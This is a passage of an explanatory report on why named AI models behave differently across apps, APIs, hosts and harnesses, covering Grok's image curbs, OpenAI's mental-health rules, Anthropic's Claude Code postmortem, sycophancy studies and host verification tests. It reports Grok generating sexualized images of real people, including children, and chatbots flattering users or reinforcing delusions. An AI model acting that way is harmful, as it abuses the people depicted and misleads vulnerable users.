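In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok alter photos of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. xAI and X responded by restricting the product.

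The first change came on 9 January, when Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The separate Grok app still generated pictures for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend.

On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing. This applied to everyone, including subscribers. In places where such images of real people are illegal, X also began to block users from generating them. Kapoor (2026) quotes the statement in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The statement doesn't specify whether the measures were classifiers, new instructions or something else. It also doesn't list the places, so users could not look up which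 rules applied to them.

The restrictions worked only in part. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a think tank's mid-January analysis, which found that an overwhelming majority of the content users made with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts after the announcement. Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many sexualized images. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the chatbot still produced them when asked, even after warnings that the people pictured were vulnerable or would be humiliated. xAI responded with the words "Legacy Media Lies".

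X's statement mentioned only the Grok account and Grok inside X, which matches what the reporters found. The difference between the two surfaces suggests that xAI restricted one of them without changing the image model's abilities. A version record for the model would not have shown a change in either case.

### OpenAI's rules on delusions and reliance

OpenAI updated the mental health policy in its Model Spec on 27 October 2025. The section on self-harm now also covers signs of delusions and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge a person's feelings without endorsing a false belief. A new section discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. OpenAI put this section at the root level, so neither developers nor users can override it.

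Editing the Spec doesn't change replies until OpenAI trains a model on the new rules or builds them into the product. OpenAI had done much of that work before this update. It had been routing sensitive messages since September and had retrained GPT-5 on 3 October. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its automated tests rated 92% of the retrained model's replies as compliant, compared with 27% for the previous version, also called GPT-5. OpenAI said the Spec update made some longstanding goals more explicit.

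If a user found ChatGPT more skeptical that autumn of a theory about aircraft stealing people's thoughts, the cause could have been the new weights or the router. Later replies may also depend on earlier chats, because OpenAI has developed "safety summaries" that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation into another.

### Should users be told?

The providers' best argument is speed. When people are using a product to make abusive images of children, nobody wants the company to wait for a new model or write a careful changelog before acting. Filters also allow earlier releases. Anthropic says it would have had to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months without its very broad biology classifier.

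The need for speed can justify acting before explaining, but not staying silent afterwards. To justify that silence, providers have to argue that attackers can learn from each notice that a request has crossed a line. This argument has some force, but Anthropic showed notices from the first day for cybersecurity and biology, where it feared attackers most. It hid only the limits on AI development, and by its own account it used secrecy there in place of a stronger filter because it hadn't had time to make those limits robust.

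The argument hardly applies to ChatGPT's safety router, because a person in distress isn't trying to defeat it. A notice could conceivably upset someone at a bad moment, though Turley doesn't mention this in his explanation. A small label with the model's name, like the one in Claude, would probably avoid most of that risk.

Users have a practical reason to want to know when a filter or routing has changed what they receive, in addition to the principle that people who pay for one model should not silently receive another. If a filter visibly refuses a harmless question, they can rephrase it, try a different product or report the mistake. Anthropic asks for such reports and says they help it narrow its filters. Users can't report a mistake they don't know about, so a hidden filter's errors are likely to last longer.

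When Fable 5 switches to Opus, customers who pay by use are charged Opus rates for the reply, which partly addresses the complaint about paying for one model and getting another. But as of September 2026, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model produces any output, including harmless requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and that false positives are rarest in those categories.

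## Why did Claude Code get worse in spring 2026 while the model stayed the same?

Claude Code runs a Claude model inside a harness, the software that gives an agent its tools, manages its memory and sets its defaults. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and worse at programming. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes. These changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work.

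The first change was to a setting (S), the second to the context (C) and the third to the instructions (I) in the expression `reply = F(M(W, I, C, T, S))`. The weights (W) stayed the same.

### Less reasoning by default

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at high reasoning effort by default. Some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Users could switch back with a command, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

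The change lasted longer for many subscribers. The 7 April entry in Anthropic's *Changelog* lists high effort as restored for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code with an API key or through a cloud host, but it doesn't list individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. They got high effort back on the two 4.6 models about two weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). That change came in version 2.1.117, although the postmortem gives 2.1.116 as the version that resolved all three problems.

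### Lost reasoning

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a payment form, leaves for 90 minutes and then returns to the same session. Normally the model still receives its earlier reasoning, so when it edits a second file, it can see why it changed the first. But after 90 minutes the prompt cache has expired, and the model has to process the whole conversation again. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, describes an extreme case in which reprocessing 900,000 tokens of context would use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance.

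On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn of the session. The model still received its earlier edits and tool calls, but not the reasons for most of them. If the programmer sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model also lost the reasoning from the current turn.

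This explains the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported. The repeated clearing also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

### A limit of 25 words

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model wrote more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added length limits to Claude Code's system prompt. One instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", and another limited final replies to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Combined with other edits to the prompt, the limits made the model worse at programming, and Anthropic removed them on 20 April. The limits had also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

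Anthropic doesn't explain in detail how limiting the model's text can make its code worse. A likely reason is that whatever the model writes between tool calls becomes part of its input for the next step, so writing less gives it less to work from. The company does say that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems.

### Why it looked like a general decline

The table combines the dates in the postmortem with those in the release notes.

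| Period in 2026 | Medium effort by default | Reasoning discarded | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | In sessions resumed after an hour | No |
| 7–9 April | Pro and Max plans | In sessions resumed after an hour | No |
| 10–15 April | Pro and Max plans | No | No |
| 16–19 April | Pro and Max plans, on 4.6 models | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | Pro and Max plans, on 4.6 models, until version 2.1.117 | No | No |

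A user who started a new session for each task would have noticed only shallower reasoning in March. A user who kept returning to old sessions would also have noticed the forgetfulness, starting three weeks later. A user who tried Opus 4.7 on its first day got a new model and a new prompt together, and had no earlier experience of that model for comparison. Users therefore disagreed about the symptoms and when they started. Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

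On 26 March, the day the reasoning bug went live, Anthropic also announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at peak hours, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026). If a user's allowance suddenly ran out early, either the bug or the peak-hour change could have been the cause, but Anthropic had announced only the peak-hour change.

The API is a useful comparison because Anthropic says it could confirm immediately that the API was unaffected, though it published no figures. Developers who use the API supply their own instructions, conversation history and effort setting. If a tester gives the same tasks to the same model through Claude Code and through the API, and only Claude Code gets worse, the harness is the likely cause. If both get worse, the cause is more likely to be the weights or the servers. The tester has to set the same effort level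 in both, or the comparison will mostly measure the effect of that setting.

### How the faults got through

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour and arose from the interaction of three systems: Claude Code's handling of context, the API and the model's extended reasoning. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff therefore missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

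Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but it missed the bug with Opus 4.6.

Idle sessions are routine for some users, although the company called them a "corner case". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new sessions. A test suite that starts every task in a fresh session would never trigger this bug.

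Anthropic missed the problem with the length limits for a different reason. It had tested them for several weeks, and the evaluations it ran showed no decline. During the investigation, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method xAI had used on Grok's instructions in July 2025. On one evaluation, the length limits lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

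The method can miss lines that matter. If a prompt contains two instructions to be brief and either is enough to cause the damage, deleting only one changes nothing. This could have happened here, because Anthropic says the harm came from the limits in combination with other edits. The method can also flag harmless lines. If engineers make 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about one apparent effect by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed a similar drop, but Anthropic doesn't say how many lines and evaluations it tried.

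### How many tasks it takes to see 3%

Suppose a model passes 70% of its programming tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. If each prompt gets its own set of tasks, the number of tasks needed per prompt is approximately:

`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²`

p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. With pass rates of 0.70 and 0.67, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,750 tasks for each prompt. The tasks also have to be independent, so ten bugs in one program count for less than ten bugs in ten programs.

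Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because neither prompt can get an easier set by luck. Only tasks with different results are evidence of a change. If 6% of tasks pass only with the old prompt and 3% pass only with the new one, the difference is still three points. But the part of the formula in square brackets shrinks from 0.43 to about 0.09, so about 780 tasks are enough.

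How much this saves depends on how consistent the model is. If random variation between runs makes the results differ on 20% of tasks, the test needs about 1,700 tasks. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this variation.

Anthropic doesn't say whether "3%" means percentage points or a share of the original score. A relative 3% drop would take a score of 70% to 67.9%, and reliably detecting that would take about 7,600 tasks per prompt if each prompt were tested on a separate set. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of tasks or the margin of error, so outsiders can't judge how certain the result is.

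An outside group would have had little chance of detecting this drop. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day directly in Claude Code. To be statistically significant, a change has to reach about 13.8% over one day, 4.8% over a week (350 tasks), or 2.3% over 1,400 tasks. The length limits were live for four days, in which the tracker would have run about 200 tasks.

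Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Newer models may well need fewer instructions. But small or narrow evaluations can miss a loss, and Anthropic's first tests of the length limits hadn't found one either.

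### The faults of 2025 were in the servers

Anthropic had published a similar account seven months earlier, about poor replies in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users at first mistook the problem for normal variation. Three bugs caused it: a routing error sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, a second bug corrupted the model's output, and a third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips. At its worst, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

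The weights hadn't changed in 2025 either, but the faults were in M, the computation that runs the model, so they also affected developers using the API and customers of other companies' clouds. Comparing Claude Code with the API could have isolated the 2026 faults, but it would have been much less useful in 2025.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) says that the company never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Lowering the default effort is compatible with both statements because the model itself stays the same, but users can still get worse code because the model reasons less.

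After the 2025 faults, Anthropic also promised to run quality evaluations in more places. In the Hacker News discussion of the 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one user asked why those evaluations hadn't caught the reasoning bug or the prompt change. Anthropic doesn't mention the earlier promise in the postmortem, but it makes new ones, including tighter controls on prompt edits.

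### Outside measurements

The most detailed outside evidence came from a complaint that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed on GitHub on 2 April. The analysis covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions. According to *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), the agent read 6.6 files for every edit until 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 in the following two weeks. The share of edits to files the agent hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

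These figures fit the complaint that the agent had stopped looking at code before editing it. But most of the fall came before 4 March, the date of the first change in the postmortem. Cherny, replying on Hacker News as bcherny, pointed to a change on 9 February that made Opus 4.6 set the length of its own reasoning by default. The logs start on 30 January, before Opus 4.6 came out, so a change of model may explain part of the fall.

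The analysis is also weaker evidence for other reasons. Claude wrote it from the logs of one heavy user, who ran one to three sessions at once in February and ten or more, on more projects, in March. The analysis also treats the disappearance of reasoning from the logs in March as part of the problem, but Cherny said that this change affected only the display.

A more widely shared but less reliable measurement came from the company BridgeMind, which reported on 12 April that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its BridgeBench test and called this proof of a downgrade. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. VentureBeat reports that on the six tasks common to both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, a difference that one unlucky answer could explain.

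*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites two further measurements. The security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks, but the article doesn't describe the test in enough detail to assess it. Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. These rates are almost the same, and because they come from two different models, they can't show the effect of a change in the harness.

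Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut quality to save it. The company told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, but it attributed the problems in Claude Code to the specific faults in the postmortem. The suspicion is hard to test, because less reasoning and shorter histories reduce waiting times, users' costs and Anthropic's costs. The bug is poor evidence that Anthropic was deliberately saving computing power, since it caused extra cache misses.

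Critics had a stronger case about communication. Anthropic had announced the lower effort level in its release notes, but it left the reasoning bug fix and the length limits out of its notes for 10 and 16 April. On 11 April, a day after the fix, an Anthropic employee said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, not a detailed explanation weeks later. Anthropic had come closer to this in 2025, when its public status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) reported an investigation that was still under way.

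InfoQ also reports two complaints from Reddit that the postmortem doesn't resolve. One user said instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic removed the length limits. This could be true even if Anthropic removed the lines it quoted, since the prompt may have contained other such instructions. Others said Claude Code passes work to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expect and shows this only in its detailed logs. In an automated pipeline, users might not notice the weaker work until several tasks later.

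## Why does one named model behave differently across apps, APIs and hosts?

In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 became forgetful in Claude Code, but Anthropic said the API was not affected. A model can behave differently in two places because every app and API has its own product layer. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, vary even more because many hosts sell access to the same model and each sets it up differently.

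### What differs between services

The system prompt is the most obvious difference. Anthropic doesn't apply its app prompt updates to the API, so the passage on voting that it added in November 2026 affects people who use Claude Opus 5 in the app. A product built on the API gets similar guidance only if its developer writes it.

Services also differ in their tools and filters. Only a service with web search can find this morning's news, and one service's filters may block a request that another service accepts.

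Default settings control how the model picks its words. Temperature sets how random the choice is. At zero the model almost always picks the most likely next token. At higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often, which makes answers more varied and sometimes less accurate. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95%.

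Numerical precision matters mainly when comparing hosts. A host can save memory and money by rounding the model's weights to fewer digits, which is called quantization. The rounding rarely changes a short answer, but small errors can accumulate over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Software uses a chat template to turn a conversation into labeled tokens. The template has to match the format used in the model's training. If the template is faulty, the model may ignore instructions or answer in text when it should have called a tool.

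Context limits also vary, because long conversations take up a lot of memory. A host may accept less text than the model can handle and reject or cut the excess. If it cuts the beginning, the model loses its earliest instructions.

Finally, a host's software can fail to recognize a tool call. A chatbot user may then see a line of code instead of an answer, and an agent may stop, or continue without information it needed.

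### The same questions in the app and the API

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the browser and through the matching APIs. Their nine benchmarks covered skills such as school math and general knowledge, as well as social bias and flattery. They asked each question five times in the app and five times through the API, always in a fresh chat with memory off. They turned off web search in ChatGPT and Claude, and asked Gemini not to use it. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to come between them.

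API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than app answers. All seven systems did worse in the app, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Some gaps on single benchmarks were much larger. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the app.

The choice between app and API could reverse a ranking. On the test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). The apps were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the app and 96.9% through the API.

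Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. They added copies of the apps' system prompts circulating online, which made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's. But across the five systems with available prompts, the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than 3.4.) Changing the temperature and top-p had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning setting had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons.

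Some other part of the app may therefore be responsible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the system prompt, because the circulating copies of it may be incomplete or out of date. The researchers also had to match apps to APIs by name and documentation. If a company runs different weights in its app and its API, some of the gap comes from the model itself.

### Flattery and delusions

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 chatbot replies to personal disputes posted on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In 1,000 of the posts, Reddit users had blamed the writer. GPT-4o graded whether each chatbot's reply validated the writer anyway, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing.

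For another 1,000 disputes, the chatbots judged each side's account separately. In one, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the reversed version the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that tells both of them they were not in the wrong counts as sycophantic, because it has agreed with whoever was asking.

| Chatbot | Sycophantic replies in the app | Through the API |
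|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

The DeepSeek app was less sycophantic overall than the API, mostly because it cleared both sides in only 43% of two-sided disputes, compared with 82.3% through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony might explain this. That seems unlikely to be the whole answer, because the same Chinese company runs the app and the API. A difference in instructions or formatting is at least as plausible, especially since these questions required a one-word verdict, but the study can't establish the cause.

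Wang and colleagues used disputes from the same collection and also found more flattery in the apps than through the API. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher on resisting flattery through the API, and Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 19 points higher. Two independent studies found this tendency, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. However, validation and gentle criticism can be appropriate, so a higher score on the first group of disputes isn't always a fault.

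Results from longer conversations were less clear. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, each 20 turns long. Half took place in ChatGPT and half through the API, using model names that OpenAI provides for testing ChatGPT's models. Two research assistants graded each reply for behaviors such as flattery, reinforcing delusions and suggesting outside help.

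GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and in the app it referred the user to help 40 times as often. ChatGPT's safety router may explain part of this difference, since it diverted some sensitive messages away from GPT-4o. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app than through the API, but the difference was smaller.

The API also changed. The researchers compared their GPT-5 results from early October 2025 with another project's mid-August test, which used the same conversation openings. Harmful behaviors outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in August, and the ratio was about the reverse in October. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 on 3 October, which may explain the reversal if the API name pointed to the new weights by the time of the October test. Anyone comparing October app results with August API results would have mistaken this change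 for a difference between app and API.

In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the website and the API of each model (*Dual Standards*, 2026). GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified 18% of the website replies as moderated for both models, compared with 9% of the API replies for Gemini and 13% for GPT-5.

These figures are weaker evidence. The gap for GPT-5 is only five statements, which could be chance, and the human and automated judges often disagreed about which reply was more moderated. The researchers also put an introductory sentence in the system prompt for the API but in the user's message on the website, and a sentence's position can change a model's reply. A separate classifier labeled 82% of website replies and 58% of API replies as moderated, a bigger gap in the same direction.

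An app can also change while its API stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes repeated tests of how far chatbots endorse a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast's endorsement averaged 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In the next round, the API average was still about 75, but the web average had dropped to 5.5, with many replies scoring zero. Because the API average barely moved, new weights are an unlikely explanation unless xAI replaced them only on the web. Gemini 3 Pro differed in the opposite direction in that round, scoring 35.7 on the web and 15.0 through the API.

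### Research that tests only the API

Most researchers use the API because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically and control the settings. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy in which 96% relied mainly on APIs. If the apps flatter people more than the APIs do, as Klem and Peters found for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, this research underestimates the flattery most of the public experiences.

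The gap between app and API scores changes with the model and the behavior, so adding a few points to every API score would not correct for it. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also found a gap when seven models answered psychological questionnaires. The API versions scored lower on hostility than the app versions, although one might expect stricter safeguards in an app.

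API tests are still useful for measuring the effect of a deliberate change, as in the New York Times test of Grok's published prompts. But a claim about the advice ChatGPT gives its users has to be tested in ChatGPT itself.

Such tests are slow. Research assistants in the Princeton study by Kirgis and colleagues copied messages back and forth by hand. Lipphardt and colleagues did the same after ChatGPT and Gemini blocked their automated browser. Wang and colleagues automated their tests but sent at most 150 questions every three hours, and they warn that a company's terms of service may forbid automation even for research.

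### Testing whether a host runs the model it sells

With an open-weight model, a customer can compare a host's output with that of the original weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) provides a statistical test for this comparison. Because answers vary by chance, the test checks whether two sets of them could plausibly have come from the same source.

The tester sends the same prompts, about 25 of them, to the original model (A) and the host (B), and collects around ten answers per prompt from each. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and calculates the share of positions with the same character. From these similarities it computes a distance:

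`distance = average within A + average within B − 2 × (average between A and B)`

If the host runs the same model with the same settings, an answer from A should resemble one from B as much as it resembles another from A. The average similarities within A, within B and between the two are then about equal, so the distance is close to zero. In an invented example, the averages are 0.30 within A, 0.40 within B and 0.31 between them, which gives a distance of 0.30 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.08.

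To check whether a distance of 0.08 is more than chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers, split them into two new groups and calculate the distance again. Repeating this many times shows how large a distance chance alone produces. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles produce a distance of at least 0.08, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

In trials, the test detected known alterations, such as rounded weights, in a median of 77.4% of attempts. Gao and colleagues also tried it on 31 services from nine hosts that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They allowed for ordinary rounding by flagging a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. The test flagged 11 of the 31 services, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

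The services from Perplexity failed every test. In one example, where the prompt broke off in the middle of a book title, three answers from Perplexity all continued with the same New York publisher and year, while the original weights produced a different continuation each time. An exam with one right answer per question could easily fail to detect this loss of variety. Some hosts' output differed from the original model's as much as a different model's output did.

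Liang is a cofounder of Together AI, one of the hosts that passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no host received the results before publication.

A flagged service isn't necessarily worse, since larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in programming scores. The test also doesn't show whether rounding, settings or a template caused the difference. Outsiders can't compare a closed model such as GPT-5 with its original weights, but they can detect changes over time by comparing an API's current answers with its earlier ones.

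### Kimi's vendor tests

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them. It built a test to check how the models call tools on other hosts. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API. It measures whether the model calls a tool in the same situations and whether each call has the format the tool requires.

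In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from 15 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls through Moonshot's own API, all in the correct format. On the host Fireworks, it also got the format right every time but made only 1,703 calls, 13% fewer. An agent on Fireworks would therefore sometimes answer directly where one on Moonshot's API would have looked something up. Some variation is normal, but the model made 1,984 calls on Moonshot's faster Turbo service, a difference of only about 1%.

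A host isn't always responsible for a failure. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's tool-call results on vLLM, a free program that many hosts use to run models. Its main advice is to use copies of Kimi K2 with a corrected chat template. Moonshot distributes the chat template with the weights, so a host that followed the original files exactly could still have had the problem.

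Moonshot AI later extended the tests. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, says users of K2 Thinking often reported odd benchmark scores, many of them caused by wrong temperature or top-p settings. Moonshot locked both settings for the model's thinking mode in its own API, but still found widespread differences between other hosts and its own service.

The newer version first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then runs tests for specific faults. One test uses images to check how the host prepares visual input. Another uses competition math, where the very long answers expose rounding errors and memory faults that short tests miss. Kimi K2.6 scored 98.4% on the math test through Moonshot's API, which gives other hosts a target. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so it costs far more than the Llama audits, which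 cost a dollar or less.

Moonshot promises a public ranking of hosts, but its announcement gives scores only for its own API. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, so results from customers or independent testers would be more convincing. It has released most of the tests, so others can check its claims.

Some resellers may substitute a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The researchers applied the test by Gao and colleagues to three of them. At one, the output sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed significantly from OpenAI's on both competition math and difficult science questions. The researchers also warn that passing the test doesn't prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

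### DeepSeek's filter and DeepSeek's weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so researchers can separate what the models learned in training from what the company's app blocks. The training and the app both restrict political subjects, but in different ways.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 test of five Chinese chatbots. The researchers asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They decrypted the traffic between the browser and each company's servers, which let them read text that the browser never displayed or soon removed. DeepSeek's app, running DeepSeek-V3, blocked 88 of the 240 question versions at least once in five attempts.

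The software sometimes blocked a question before the model answered, and it blocked the same questions in all five attempts. The chat then showed what looked like an ordinary refusal, and only a code in the traffic revealed the filter.

But about 62% of the blocks came after DeepSeek had begun to send an answer. When someone asked who leads China, for example, the answer would include Xi Jinping's name, and the software would replace the whole answer with an error message. The interrupted answers were on average almost as long as complete ones. Since the model had already produced the text, these blocks are strong evidence of a filter outside the weights. They were less consistent than the other blocks, probably because the model words its answer differently each time.

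People who download the weights of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 don't get this filter, but the model still censors some subjects, even when it runs on a private computer. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models didn't treat as harmful.

In 97.3% of these cases, R1 gave a stock statement favorable to the Chinese government, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. The other 2.7% were explicit refusals. Both kinds of reply lacked the reasoning that R1 normally writes before it answers. A tester who counted only refusals would conclude that the downloaded model has almost no political censorship.

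The two studies can't show whether the app or the weights censor more. They used different models and questions, and Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 had censored. A direct comparison would require asking the same DeepSeek version the same questions in the app and on a private computer.

US government tests also point to training as a cause. NIST, the American standards agency, found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives at a rate of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The article attributes the pattern to the model itself, since the weights run locally.

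Language can matter even more for other models. In a later evaluation, NIST found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so testing its weights only in English would miss most of the censorship.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from a group of mostly Western models, but the version of R1 hosted by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, did not. On American politics, the two versions of R1 gave almost the same answers. If the censorship is in the weights, the AWS version should have it too, unless AWS formats the prompts differently, adds instructions or runs altered weights. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

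Any host of R1 may be running altered weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that independent groups have changed R1's political behavior without training a new model from scratch. A customer who chooses "DeepSeek-R1" from a host's menu may therefore get the original restrictions, weaker ones or different ones, but not the filter in DeepSeek's app.

### Other companies' models inside Grok Bot

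A product's name may not even identify the company that made the model. On 7 October 2026 Elon Musk announced that Grok Bot, an agent app his AI business launched in August, would start to use Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney, the music generator Suno and other outside models. The app had previously run only on models made by the business, which is now part of SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

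Musk wrote that SpaceX would use "the best back end model for any given task" but didn't say which tasks would go to which model. He was announcing a plan, so his post isn't evidence of how much work Claude has since done for Grok Bot's users. He also didn't mention a label, like the one in the Claude app, showing users which model wrote a reply.

If Claude Opus 5.5 writes a report for a Grok Bot user, it presumably works with SpaceX's instructions and tools, so the report may differ from what the same model would write in the Claude app. If the report is better than one from September, the user could easily think that Grok had improved.

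## Why do version records miss these changes?

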